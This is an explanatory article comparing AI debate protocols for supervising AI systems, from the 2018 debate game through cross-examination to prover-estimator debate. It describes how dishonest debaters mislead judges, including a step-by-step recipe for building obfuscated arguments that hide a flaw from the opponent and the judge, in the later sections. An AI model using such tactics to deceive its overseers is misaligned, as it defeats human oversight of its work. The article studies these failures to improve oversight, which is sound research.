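# Debate protocols compared: cross-examination, doubly-efficient debate and prover-estimator debate, and where each fails

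## What a debate protocol has to achieve

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult for a person to check. Two AI systems argue about a claim in front of a judge, who sees only a small part of the argument and names a winner. Developers use that verdict as a reward in training. A debate protocol is the set of rules that determines who speaks when, who chooses what to examine next, and what reward each side receives. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the original protocol in *AI safety via debate* (2018). A team at OpenAI added cross-examination in 2019. Doubly-efficient debate followed in 2023, and prover-estimator debate in 2025. A further protocol, from October 2026, lets one debater reject an argument for being too sensitive to small errors.

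### Rewarding work that nobody can check in full

Developers train AI systems by rewarding good output, which is easy when a program can check the output, as with a numerical answer or code that has a test suite. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that a program can't check in this way, in which an AI agent carries out a research project in quantitative social science. The agent has to make many decisions with more than one defensible choice and meet some requirements that nobody writes down. For instance, it should not compute hundreds of subgroup statistics and then build the paper around the most surprising one. A reader of the finished paper sees one clean result and would have to go back through the whole analysis to find out how the agent arrived at it.

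Contracts raise the same difficulty. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage of a long contract has to be right. But no developer can pay lawyers to read an entire contract for each training example.

Scalable oversight is the problem of how to reward the right behaviour when people cannot efficiently judge the justification for it, as Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) put it in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. Rewarding whatever looks good to the person checking does not solve this problem. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare that approach to paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson, which encourages lazy and incorrect answers.

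### The debate game and its descent to one small question

In the 2018 game, both debaters see a question and each states an answer, though they may agree. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, Bob says Bali, and Bali sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. The debaters follow a single line of argument instead of listing everything relevant to the choice, and a debater who abandons that line ("no, Hawaii!") loses. The full case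 for an answer is a tree of points, replies and replies to replies, far too large to show to anyone. But if both debaters are strong, the one path they choose through the tree is evidence about all of it. Similarly, an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is probably stronger by watching one game and counting the score.

All this depends on the claim that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. They tested a toy version of debate on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that was given only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were random, it identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to name a false digit at the start, accuracy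 rose to 88.9%. It was 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit to a digit.

A single debate transcript proves little, since the losing side may have argued badly. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, made this point in a 2021 interview with Filan and said that the value of debate lies in the training signal, which after many rounds should produce a model that gives correct answers because those answers win. She added that developers can train a second model to imitate the human verdicts, so that a person need not judge every debate.

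Free-form argument proved a poor way to narrow a debate to a small question. In the OpenAI trials, where people played the debaters, the dishonest player could ignore awkward questions, pretend to misunderstand them, or steer the exchange towards the stronger parts of a bad argument. To address this, the team introduced explicit recursion. In a recursive debate, Alice supports her claim with several smaller claims, called subclaims. One of them is chosen, and the next round concerns only that one. The rounds continue until a claim is small enough for the judge to decide directly, and that verdict settles the whole debate.

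Irving and colleagues give a mathematical example. Suppose the question is how many primes are below a very large number *x*. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob picks a wrong one. Alice splits that half again, Bob picks again, and after enough halvings they are arguing about whether a single number is prime. For a range of about a million numbers, this takes 20 rounds. The judge only does some subtraction and tests one number.

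### How far the game reaches in theory

To see how much such a judge could decide, the 2018 paper replaces the person with an algorithm *H* that reads statements and returns true or false. *H* must run in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. By itself *H* can decide only what it can work out alone. If an AI system may show it an answer *x* to a question *q*, it can also decide every question with a checkable answer, those for which

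∃*x*: *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1.

Now let an opponent reply with *y*. Alice wins if some statement of hers survives every possible reply:

∃*x* ∀*y*: *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1.

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the debate can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This follows from a known result that every PSPACE problem can be translated into an equivalent formula of this alternating kind, which two perfect players evaluate by debating it.

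The theorem makes a large assumption, that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy, and do not expect real machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. They take it to suggest that the judge's weakness need not be what limits the method.

The judge's share of the work can be very small. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of the input and the debate a judge has to read, again with all-powerful debaters. In one of its constructions, Alice writes out every step of a computation, Bob names one step as faulty, and the judge reads Bob's pointer and checks that step. For a circuit of *s* logic gates, the judge reads at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits. That is about 23 bits for a million gates, although Alice has to write out the values of all million gates.

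### The judge as an oracle, and two guarantees

*H* was an algorithm whose code one could in principle analyse, but a person's judgement has no code. Later theory therefore models the judge as a human-judgement oracle, a box whose workings nobody can inspect. It answers one small yes-or-no question at a time, such as "Does this paper support the modelling assumption?"

Complexity theory has theorems on how a weak checker can verify the work of one powerful, untrusted machine, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues note in their 2023 paper that the main ones fail once the work includes calls to an oracle for human judgment. Debate therefore adds a second machine and relies on competition between the two to make verification possible. The debaters may also consult the oracle, which in practice means that they predict, from their training, how a person would answer. Only the judge's own questions take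 up human time.

This model defines the oracle as correct. Real judges have biases, and there is a limit to how much a protocol can correct for them. In the comments on his post with Brown-Cohen, Irving describes debate as a faster way to evaluate a huge computation that people could otherwise carry out in full, branch by branch. If systematic bias makes the full computation wrong, the problem exists even without debate.

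Given an oracle, a protocol needs two guarantees. Completeness means that an honest defender of a true claim can win whatever the challenger does. If 66 of 99 papers support the assumption, for example, Alice can win by reporting that. Soundness means that an honest challenger can defeat a false claim whatever its defender does. If only 49 papers support the assumption, Bob can win. Either guarantee is trivial without the other, since a judge who rejects every claim is sound and a judge who accepts every claim is complete.

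The 2023 paper states both as probabilities. When the debater on the correct side plays honestly, the judge must accept a true claim with probability at least *c* and a false one with probability at most *s*, where *c* is above one half and *s* is below it. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap between them. The definition also requires the honest debater to win within a time limit, even against an opponent with unlimited computing time.

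### What training will settle on

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts a protocol as successful if Alice answers almost all questions correctly in every equilibrium of the game, meaning every point at which training could come to rest. It uses equilibria because a developer can't predict what two models will do, once each has trained to maximise its own reward, just from knowing that an honest debater *can* win. The protocols differ in the kind of equilibrium for which this success has been proved.

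A dominant strategy is a player's best strategy whatever the opponent does. In the prime-counting debate, Alice wins with a true count against any strategy Bob uses, so she doesn't need to guess what he will try.

A Stackelberg equilibrium is the outcome when one player commits to a strategy first and the other then plays the best response to it. In rock-paper-scissors, if one player commits to rock, the other plays paper, which is a good choice only because of that commitment. In prover-estimator debate, Alice commits first. The soundness proof shows that for each fixed Alice, some Bob can keep her reward low, but it constructs that Bob by playing the same Alice against herself, so a different Alice may require a different Bob. Li and colleagues regard this as a much weaker guarantee than making honesty a dominant strategy, which they expect would make training more stable and tractable.

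### Four questions for any protocol

Anyone choosing a protocol, or assessing a debate that others have run, needs the same kinds of facts about each protocol. Four questions cover most of the differences. We answer them first for the 2018 game, played recursively as in the prime count.

1. What earns a reward? The judge's final verdict and nothing else. Later protocols also pay for other things, such as spotting an error in the opponent's probability estimates.
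2. How many questions does the judge answer? One of substance, at the end, plus simple checks that each split adds up.
3. How much do the debaters compute? The theorem sets no limit, and its perfect players may need an enormous amount.
4. Who chooses the next subclaim? Bob, who points to the half that he says is wrong. Barnes and colleagues had no settled rule for this, and to be conservative they let the dishonest player choose in their trials.

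### A claim with 970,299 steps

The work each protocol requires is easier to compare on one example. In an example from Li and colleagues, a certain statistical modelling assumption is justified if a majority of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Adding two more levels makes such a claim much harder to check. Suppose that Alice splits her claim into 99 subclaims, each subclaim rests on 99 smaller ones, and each of those rests on 99 final steps that a judge could check directly. This decomposition has width 99 and depth 3, with 99 × 99 × 99 = 970,299 final steps. At one minute per step, a judge working 2,000 hours a year would need about eight years to check them all.

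How the subclaims combine matters as much as how many there are. In the chain version, every subclaim must hold, like the steps of a mathematical proof. In the evidence version, a majority must hold, so at least 50 of 99. When Alice defends a claim in this version, she says that 66 of its 99 subclaims hold and concedes the other 33. Both sides agree beforehand on the rule for combining subclaims, and Alice loses immediately if her answers don't imply her claim under that rule.

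Now suppose the top claim is false. In the chain version, a single false step among the 970,299 is enough to make it false. In the evidence version, at most 49 of the 99 subclaims can be true, so at least 17 of the 66 that Alice vouches for must be false. The same count applies beneath each false subclaim that she goes on to defend.

| | Chain version | Evidence version |
|---|---|---|
| A claim holds if | all 99 subclaims hold | at least 50 of 99 hold |
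| Alice says that | all 99 hold | 66 of 99 hold |
| Fewest false subclaims, if the claim is false | 1 of 99 | 17 of the 66 |
| Fewest false final steps, if the top claim is false | 1 of 970,299 | 4,913 (17³) of the 287,496 (66³) she relies on |

In the ideal case, Bob can always tell which subclaims are false. Alice lists 99 subclaims and Bob picks a false one, which narrows the debate to 9,801 final steps. She splits that subclaim into 99 more, and his next pick leaves 99 steps. In the third round he picks a false step, the judge answers one question about it, and Alice loses, having written out 297 subclaims in all. If her claim is true and she answers honestly, Bob can only pick a true step, so the judge rules for Alice. Either way, the debate takes three rounds and the judge answers one question, compared with 970,299 for a full check.

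Only the judge saves work. In the chain version, unless Bob has a quicker way to recognise a false subclaim, he may have to work through all 970,299 steps himself before he can point to the right one. With limited computing power, he may know that the argument contains a flaw without being able to locate it.

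## Running a debate with cross-examination

Recursion narrows a debate to one small claim, but it also separates that claim from the text around it. In the OpenAI trials, this gave dishonest debaters a new way to win. Debaters had at most 250 characters for an argument, and Barnes and colleagues found that phrases that seemed precise often had several reasonable meanings. A dishonest debater could use such a phrase, wait for the objection, and then choose the meaning that answered it. The researchers introduced cross-examination to stop this.

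### How an ambiguous term wins a debate

One of the physics questions was about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it, floating in a tub of water. A debater defending the wrong answer argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement (the volume it takes up below the waterline) increases, so the water spills over. This argument holds only if the displacement does increase and such an increase makes the water spill.

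If "the iceberg" means only the ice, the displacement does increase, but the water doesn't spill, because the extra ice below the waterline only takes the place of the air. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill, but there is no increase. No single meaning makes both parts of the argument true. But the debater only has to defend one part at a time, and can switch meanings depending on which part the opponent attacks. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

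The judge can't rule against all ambiguous claims, since an honest debater limited to 250 characters will make them too. The honest debater can try to explain that the meaning has shifted between rounds, but the explanation uses up much of the limit and is hard for a judge to follow. This did not work reliably in the trials.

Barnes and colleagues also give an example with prime numbers, where the trick is easier to see. Alice claims that there are five primes up to 10, but there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). To support her claim, she says there are three primes up to 5 and two between 5 and 10.

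Without cross-examination, Bob can object in two ways, and Alice can answer either one. If he says that 7 is the only prime between 5 and 10, she replies that she was including 5. The judge, who concentrates on this last round, counts 5 and 7 and rules for Alice. If Bob instead says that she counted 5 twice because both her ranges contain it, she replies that "between" excludes 5.

With cross-examination, Bob first asks a copy of Alice whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. The copy is taken from the moment after she wrote her claims, and it doesn't know which objection he is planning. If it says no, Bob wins by attacking the count of two and quoting the answer. If it says yes, he wins by attacking the addition.

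### The procedure

In each round, both debaters write an argument of two to four claims at the same time, and then each objects to parts of the other's argument. A debater can concede an objection or contest it, and one contested objection becomes the subject of the next round. Instead of writing an argument, a debater may cross-examine. If Bob is asking the questions, it works like this:

1. Bob chooses something that Alice wrote earlier. It can be a claim, an objection, or an answer that she gave under cross-examination.
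2. He writes a question about it, of at most 200 characters.
3. A copy of Alice, exactly as she was just after writing that text, answers in at most 200 characters. The copy knows the debate up to that point. It has not seen Bob's later objections, the part of the argument now in dispute, or the answers of other copies.
4. Bob can ask the same question a moderate number of times, such as ten, and pick the answer that suits him best.
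5. The question and that answer go into the transcript for the judge to read, with a note of who answered.

Alice can question copies of Bob in the same way. With a language model, making a copy means running the same model on the transcript up to the chosen point. The judge doesn't see the questioning unless a debater quotes from it. Barnes explained the principle in her interview with Filan by defining a statement's meaning as whatever its author would have said it meant immediately after writing it.

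The judge assumes that at least one debater is completely honest, so convincing evidence that one of them has lied or misled decides the debate. The rules set no fixed penalty for a contradiction, but if Alice's copy says that the range excludes 5 while her current argument includes it, she loses the round and the debate. Barnes and colleagues expect judges to find it much easier to assess such a contradiction than to weigh two long arguments against each other. If a copy of Alice won't say whether a claim is true, Bob can also quote that refusal against her when she later relies on the claim.

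*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020), a later account of the same work, describes companion rules that affect the questioning. The judge decides which of two answers to a question is better, instead of whether a single claim is true. This avoids disputes over sentences such as "The king of France is bald", which is hard to call true or false because France has no king. Each round also includes an extra question about which answer is better given everything the debaters have said in that round. Bob needs this question when each of Alice's claims is true but they don't support her answer, as when she counts 5 twice, because without it he would have no single claim to attack.

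The update also has a rule for who chooses the next subclaim. After each round, both debaters say whether they will give up a small part of their score to choose. If only one is willing, that debater chooses. If both are, one is picked at random, and if neither is, the debate ends. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is can recover the lost points by winning, but a dishonest debater who keeps giving up points to search an honest argument won't find a flaw to win with.

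In the running example, this adds little to the judge's work, if we ignore the limit of four claims per argument. If Bob asks one question in each of the three rounds and repeats it ten times, Alice's copies write 30 answers, or at most 6,000 characters. The judge sees at most three of these answers with their questions, or at most 1,200 characters, and still decides only one substantive question.

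### Why the answers have to fit one plan

Barnes told Filan that she first wanted debaters to write down in advance every claim they might need. This would have stopped them from changing their story, but the list would be far too long. In the running example, Alice would have to write out all 970,299 steps. In conversation, Chelsea Voss suggested instead putting the question to a version of the debater that lacks what the debater learned later. Alice then has to behave as if she had written the list, although she answers only the few questions Bob asks. Prover-estimator debate uses similar context-free questioning in its last round.

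Suppose Alice's argument depends on a word with two meanings. If her copies always choose the same meaning, Bob attacks the part of the argument that fails under that meaning. If they vary, he attacks the part that fails under the more common meaning and keeps asking until a copy chooses it. The more common of two meanings comes up at least half the time, so the chance of not getting it in ten independent tries is at most 1 in 1,024.

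Bob also has to know enough to use the answer. Barnes and colleagues assume he does, because both debaters are copies of one model and so know the same things. A commenter on their write-up objected that two copies, each with a puzzle to solve, might spend all their effort on their own puzzle and learn nothing about the other's. Someone replied that the debaters could share their internal activations as well as their weights, so that a single network would produce both sides of the debate. They added that such details were uncertain, but less uncertain than whether the general approach would work at all.

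Sharing this much knowledge complicates training. Alice wants her copies to agree, so that Bob can't catch a contradiction. She also wants Bob to be unable to predict their answers, so that he attacks the wrong part. But Bob is a copy too. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of each other and teammates lose unless they make the same move. Teammates who choose at random often make different moves, but if they follow a rule, their opponents know it too and can beat it. Barnes and colleagues think the game has no equilibrium. If so, training would have no stable point to converge to and might produce strange or unstable behaviour.

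### From PSPACE to NEXP

Barnes and colleagues claim that cross-examination extends the PSPACE result of Irving and colleagues to NEXP, a class that contains all of PSPACE and that most computer scientists believe is larger. A problem is in NEXP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time, meaning time that may double with each symbol added to the question. The proof can also be exponentially long.

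Barnes and colleagues explain the gain with a computation of 2ⁿ steps, where *n* is the length of the question. At each step the computer's memory holds more than the judge could read. Alice gives a false account of the final contents. The two could keep halving the computation, as in the prime count, if Alice could state exactly what the memory held halfway through, but she can only describe it vaguely. After two rounds, the descriptions at the start, middle and end of the disputed stretch are all vague. Exponentially many middle states may fit the start, and exponentially many may fit the end, even if none fits both. Bob would need an unreasonable number of questions to find out which half is wrong.

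With cross-examination, Bob can ask a copy of Alice from the start of the debate for any single bit of the memory at any step. The copy doesn't know which stretch is in dispute, so its most common answers form one fixed table covering the whole computation, although nobody writes the table down. Since Alice's result is false, the table must contain an incorrect step. Bob can predict the table, so he follows the error through about *n* halvings to a single step, which involves few enough bits for the judge to read. If Alice states those bits as they are in the table, the judge sees that the step is wrong. If she changes one, Bob quotes the early copy's answer to show that she changed it.

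Consistency adds power because an ordinary debater only has to defend the path the debate takes, and can make up the details along the way. A computer can work out who wins such a game by trying every path in turn, reusing the same memory each time, so ordinary debate cannot go beyond PSPACE. A copy of the debater that can't see the path has to answer as if it were reading from one document that covers all paths. The judge can then check single entries in a document that is far too long to write out.

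*Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a 2020 forum post, also ranks debate with cross-examination above ordinary debate. It compares oversight methods by the problems they can solve in theory, assuming optimal play. The formal proof for cross-examination is in a separate document from the write-up, and one commenter found the proof hard to follow and asked for a version in standard textbook terms.

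Even if the proof is correct, it assumes debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano say that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the method only handles problems in the class MA, in which a checker with access to random numbers verifies a single written proof of polynomial length. A commenter on the 2020 ranking made a more general objection. If no physical machine can solve problems that need more than polynomial time, nobody can build the perfect players in these theorems, so safety arguments about perfect players don't cover the systems people will train. Another commenter replied that it is still useful to know what would happen at the optimum, just as a learning algorithm deserves more trust if it provably converges given unlimited data.

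### Cross-examining people, and what readers objected to

Nobody can copy a human debater, so Barnes and colleagues proposed two substitutes for copying, one of which is backtracking. If Alice gives an answer Bob didn't expect, the debate returns to the round he asked about, Alice confirms her answer, and they continue from there. This depends on good faith, since a losing debater could keep sending the debate back.

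The other substitute uses teams of two. Alice's partner leaves the room while she debates, and returns when Bob challenges one of her answers. The partner reads the debate only up to the challenged answer, then answers the same question. Bob's partner reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which answer came from Alice's partner. If the guess is correct, Bob's team wins the debate. If Alice has adapted her answer to what happened later, it should look different from her partner's. Barnes and colleagues had not tested this version when they published it, and most of the objections in the comments concern it.

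One commenter pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time. A dishonest team that expects to lose in front of the judge should therefore challenge even if it suspects nothing, and even if a wrong guess means losing the debate. Preventing this would require unfounded challenges to have almost no chance of success.

Cancelling a challenge when the two answers match would not solve the problem, because Bob's partner would already have read the whole debate. Bob could issue a challenge just to give his partner that context. If each debate allowed only one challenge, a dishonest team could use it early to prevent the honest team from issuing one.

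Another proposal in the comments was to allow only yes-or-no questions and have Alice lose immediately if her partner answers differently. Bob's partner would then have no role, and a blind guess could no longer win. But Bob could ask something so obscure that two honest people might disagree, such as whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. Alice and her partner could also agree to answer "yes" to everything. A commenter suggested reversing the wording of some questions at random to defeat this. The proposer replied that Bob can exploit this habit by choosing questions where a "yes" helps his case.

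Yes-or-no questions remove harmless differences of wording, such as one partner saying "dog" and the other "canine", but they make some kinds of cheating harder to detect. In one commenter's example, Alice thinks of a word and Bob tries to guess it. She could secretly change the word whenever he gets close, as long as the new word fits her earlier answers. Asking her partner to name the word would expose this, but a yes-or-no question might not.

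The 2020 update has a simpler version of the team rule. Alice's teammate, who has read only as far as the original statement, answers the question in her place. Nobody has to guess who wrote what, and Alice has a reason to leave clear notes about what she meant.

AI debaters don't need any of these substitutes, but judges still have to tell a real contradiction from a change of wording. This matters more because a debater can repeat a question and choose which answer to quote. Suppose Alice is honest but her copies give a careless answer one time in twenty. In ten tries, Bob has about a 40% chance of getting at least one careless answer to quote. Showing the judge all ten answers would reduce this risk but give the judge more to read. Another commenter asked about honest debaters who use one symbol for two quantities at different points in a calculation, and thought that showing the judge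 the context would probably protect them.

Another concern was that if the judge rewards only completely honest play, a model in training may gain nothing by telling fewer lies. A commenter replied that when both debaters lie, the one who lies more will usually get caught first, so there is some reward for lying less. That depends on judges ignoring contradictions that don't matter, but a debater who gets caught can always claim that the contradiction was irrelevant.

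There is little evidence that cross-examination works in practice. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate. They called cross-examination promising on the basis of several practical examples rather than a comparison of win rates with and without it. In August 2020 Barnes invited outsiders to look for flaws in the protocol, and considered offering prizes for dishonest wins if a small pilot went well. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a forum post from May 2026, proposes resuming this work with current models.

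### A consistent falsehood passes

Cross-examination can expose a debater who changes the story, but a false story that stays the same gives Bob no contradiction to quote. Suppose that in the evidence version of the running example, only 49 of the 99 papers support the modelling assumption, and Alice says that 66 do. She names the same 66 papers every time and always means the same thing by "support". Her copies confirm this, but at least 17 of those papers don't support the assumption. Bob can win if he knows one of the 17, because he can name it and the judge can read it. Questioning Alice's copies won't tell him which papers those are if the copies don't know either.

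The same goes for the single bad step in the chain version. Every copy of Alice will defend it in the same words, so questioning them doesn't help Bob find it. At the end of their experiments, Barnes and Christiano discovered that dishonest debaters can often construct arguments of this kind, with a flaw that neither side can find.

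## Recognising an argument whose flaw neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but Bob can honestly say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. That doesn't help him in a recursive debate, where he has to pick one subclaim and win on it.

### The human debates of 2019 and 2020

The debaters argued about problems from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky questions on topics from mechanics to relativity. Barnes and colleagues looked for questions that the debaters could reliably answer but that smart, attentive judges often got wrong. They also wanted the debaters to understand the answer, not just know it. A question about slinkies failed this test because videos clearly showed what a slinky does, but nobody on the team could find a convincing explanation.

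Mark Xu, Chris Painter, Mihnea Maftei and Ronny Fernandez took part in many of the later debates, along with paid contractors. The judges were online workers. After some judges gave careless verdicts, the team accepted only workers who answered all five questions of a critical reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. The second condition ensured that the debate problems would be hard for them.

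In one early debate about melting ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice varied in density. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant, to gain time, and added a new question to take control of the exchange. The team later designed rules to stop such tricks.

Those rules, including cross-examination, did not eliminate obfuscated arguments. Barnes and Christiano also found examples in free-form debates, but the tactic was less clearly useful there because a dishonest debater had easier ways to cause confusion.

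Barnes ran into an early case while playing both sides of a debate. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates the pressure of a fluid to its speed, to argue that water squirts farther from one of two pipes than from the other. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't point to the faulty step. She did have a separate argument against the conclusion, based on the impossibility of perpetual motion.

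By the end of 2020, as far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, an argument like this could be built for every physics question they were studying. They published three of them as trees of subquestions, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each subquestion has an honest and a dishonest answer. In one tree, the dishonest answer to the main question is "It speeds up", which should follow if the answer to each of two subquestions is "yes". Each of those answers rests on further subquestions.

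Such a tree is flawed if some answer doesn't follow from the ones below it, or if one of the dishonest answers is obviously worse than the honest one. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaw except to look at every subquestion. At the early branches, it was unclear even which half of the tree contained the flaw. A commenter noticed that in the ball example, the honest debater had doubted every part equally, giving the same probabilities as someone who knew only that the conclusion was false.

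### How to build one

A debater doesn't need to understand the flaw to build an obfuscated argument. Barnes and Christiano describe a method that works whether or not the answer is true. The debater, Alice, picks a related subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The subclaim has to sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support her answer. She argues that the subclaim is true and that her answer follows from it, then defends both points the same way. After many repetitions, she either is defending something true or has collected so many false assumptions that she can easily argue for a false conclusion.

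Their example from formal logic shows why Bob can't keep up. Suppose that *F* is false and Alice wants to defend it. She picks a statement *A* that is as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

1. *A*
2. If *A*, then *F*

Together these imply *F*. An if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if *A* is true, claim 2 is false, and if *A* is false, claim 1 is false. Exactly one of the two is false, but Bob can't say which without knowing whether *A* is true.

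Alice then splits both claims again. To defend *A*, she picks another uncertain statement *B*, and claims "if *B*, then *A*" and "if (if *B*, then *A*), then *A*". She defends claim 2 in the same way with a statement *C*. There are now four claims. Exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After 20 rounds of splitting there are 1,048,576 claims, and still only one is false.

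The same thing can happen with numbers. Barnes and colleagues imagine two debaters who can count exactly in small ranges but can only estimate in large ones. The debaters do happen to know the correct total for one large range. Suppose that range contains about a million numbers, the debaters can count exactly up to about a thousand, and Alice claims a total that is eight too high. She estimates the count for each half, then raises both estimates by the same amount until they add up to her false total. Bob has the same estimates, so he can't tell which half is worse and picks one at random. After ten halvings, they reach one of 1,024 small ranges. Alice has only eight errors to spread over all of these ranges, so her count for the one they reach is wrong in at most about one debate in 128.

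### The number whose factors nobody can find

Prime numbers give the clearest example, because we can say exactly why Bob can't find the flaw. It is easy to test whether a number is prime, but finding the factors of a composite number can be extremely hard.

A test can show that a number is composite, meaning that it has factors other than 1 and itself, without finding those factors. For example, if 91 were prime, then by Fermat's little theorem, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 64, so 91 is composite, but the calculation doesn't reveal that its factors are 7 and 13. The Miller-Rabin test, a more reliable method of the same kind, runs quickly even on numbers with hundreds of digits.

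Now take a composite number *x* that someone has made by multiplying two very large random primes. The RSA encryption system relies on nobody being able to factor such numbers efficiently. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe how Alice can nevertheless defend the false claim that *x* is prime:

1. Alice divides the numbers that could be factors of *x* into *q* intervals, and claims that none of the intervals contains a factor.
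2. Bob runs the Miller-Rabin test, which tells him that *x* is composite. So he knows that at least one of her claims is false.
3. Bob has to choose an interval. The test gives him no information about where the factors are, so he guesses.
4. Alice divides the chosen interval into *q* smaller ones and claims that none of these contains a factor. Bob guesses again.
5. When only one number is left, the judge divides *x* by it. Unless Bob has guessed correctly every time, the division leaves a remainder and Alice wins.

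Bob would have to know a factor of *x* to win reliably. Alice doesn't know one either, but she doesn't need one to divide a range into intervals.

Alice only needs to cover the numbers up to the square root of *x*, because a product of two different primes has exactly one prime factor in that range. For RSA-2048, a 617-digit number of this kind, that leaves more than 10³⁰⁸ candidates. With 99 intervals per round, the debate would take about 155 rounds, and Bob would find the factor by guessing about once in 10³⁰⁸ debates.

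Bob can also make his own argument. In Barnes and Christiano's version, the honest debater presents the result of the primality test together with a proof that the test works. But the dishonest debater can reply that this proof must contain a mistake that is too hard to find, which is the same objection the honest debater makes to the dishonest debater's argument.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate. The proof is much easier to check than the number is to factor, and Bob may be able to convince the judge of that. If nobody can find a mistake in a short proof, there probably isn't one, whereas failing to find a factor of *x* is almost no evidence that none exists. Debate could fail in cases where the two arguments look alike.

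### One false step among 970,299

In the chain version of the running example, Bob needed only three picks to reach the one false step, because he could recognise false subclaims. If Alice's argument is obfuscated, he has to guess. He has a 1 in 99 chance of choosing the false subclaim in each round, so his chance of reaching the false step is 1 in 99 × 99 × 99 = 970,299. Otherwise, the judge checks a true step, correctly judges it true, and rewards Alice for a false claim.

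Bob would have to repeat the debate about 673,000 times to have an even chance of hitting the false step once. At one minute per verdict, the judge would need more than five and a half years, compared with about eight years to check every step.

Guessing works far better in the evidence version, where at least 4,913 of the 287,496 final steps that Alice relies on must be false. Bob reaches a false step by guessing in about one debate in 59, so he has an even chance of catching her at least once in 41 debates. A single loss is enough to expose the false claim, because an honest Alice who makes no mistakes would never lose a debate.

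Barnes and Christiano similarly conclude that people may only be able to trust an argument if random checking would find a flaw if the argument were wrong. The argument has to be either small enough for checking to find a single flaw, or robust enough to remain correct unless it contains many flaws. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

### Why the judge can't just distrust long arguments

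A judge who ruled against every long argument in which every step matters would reject true claims, because true claims often need such arguments. If all 970,299 steps are true, a dishonest Bob can still say that there must be a mistake somewhere and that he can't locate it. An honest Bob says the same thing when one step is false, and a judge who checks one step has only a 1 in 970,299 chance of finding the mistake. Since the two cases almost always look the same to the judge, always siding with Alice means accepting false claims, while always siding with Bob means rejecting true ones.

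Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments to see what such arguments look like. One had around 30 subquestions with less than half the tree expanded. The other took more than 20 subquestions to reach the bottom of a single branch. At the bottom of the trees, the two sides differed by at most about four percentage points (100% against 96%). A judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater there, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

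Such small differences matter because they compound. If 30 independent steps each have a 96% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is about 29%. So a debater who concedes that each step is very likely true can still reject the conclusion.

An obfuscated argument might also be detectable because it doesn't match how the debater actually reached the belief, but an honest argument can have the same mismatch. A physicist may reach an answer by a shortcut she has learned from experience to trust, then have to give a much longer argument to a judge who lacks that experience. Mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years, which is another reason to doubt that obfuscated arguments are easy to recognise.

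For an obfuscated argument to succeed, Bob must also be unable to convince the judge that Alice would have found any flaw in his own argument. In the prime example, he may be able to convince the judge. In other cases, he may not know whether Alice would have found a flaw, or he may know only from having seen many similar problems, which is hard to prove in a debate.

### The remedies people considered

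The simplest remedy is to check more steps. If the budget allows, both debaters can write out their whole arguments, and a model trained to imitate a human judge can check every step for mistakes. But Barnes and Christiano point out that if this is feasible, a complicated debate is unnecessary.

A commenter suggested that each debater write out a detailed argument in advance, and that each could then quote short passages from the other's text. An honest debater who found an unsupported statement could demand the passage that supports it. Barnes answered that this works only for arguments short enough to write down in full, and that it is close to how she imagined running debates in practice. Doubly-efficient debate, a later protocol, is built around this restriction.

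Another commenter thought that Bob should start a debate about whether Alice's argument is obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but she worried that the reasons for suspicion might be impossible to defend. Someone who has solved many physics problems may sense that one approach will get messy and another will be cleaner, but have no further argument for it. In a similar case she discussed with Filan, one debater knows from experience that a problem is easier to solve by looking at energy than at forces, and the other claims the opposite experience. To settle this by debate, they would have to argue about how well each approach had worked on thousands of past problems, and neither would remember the details.

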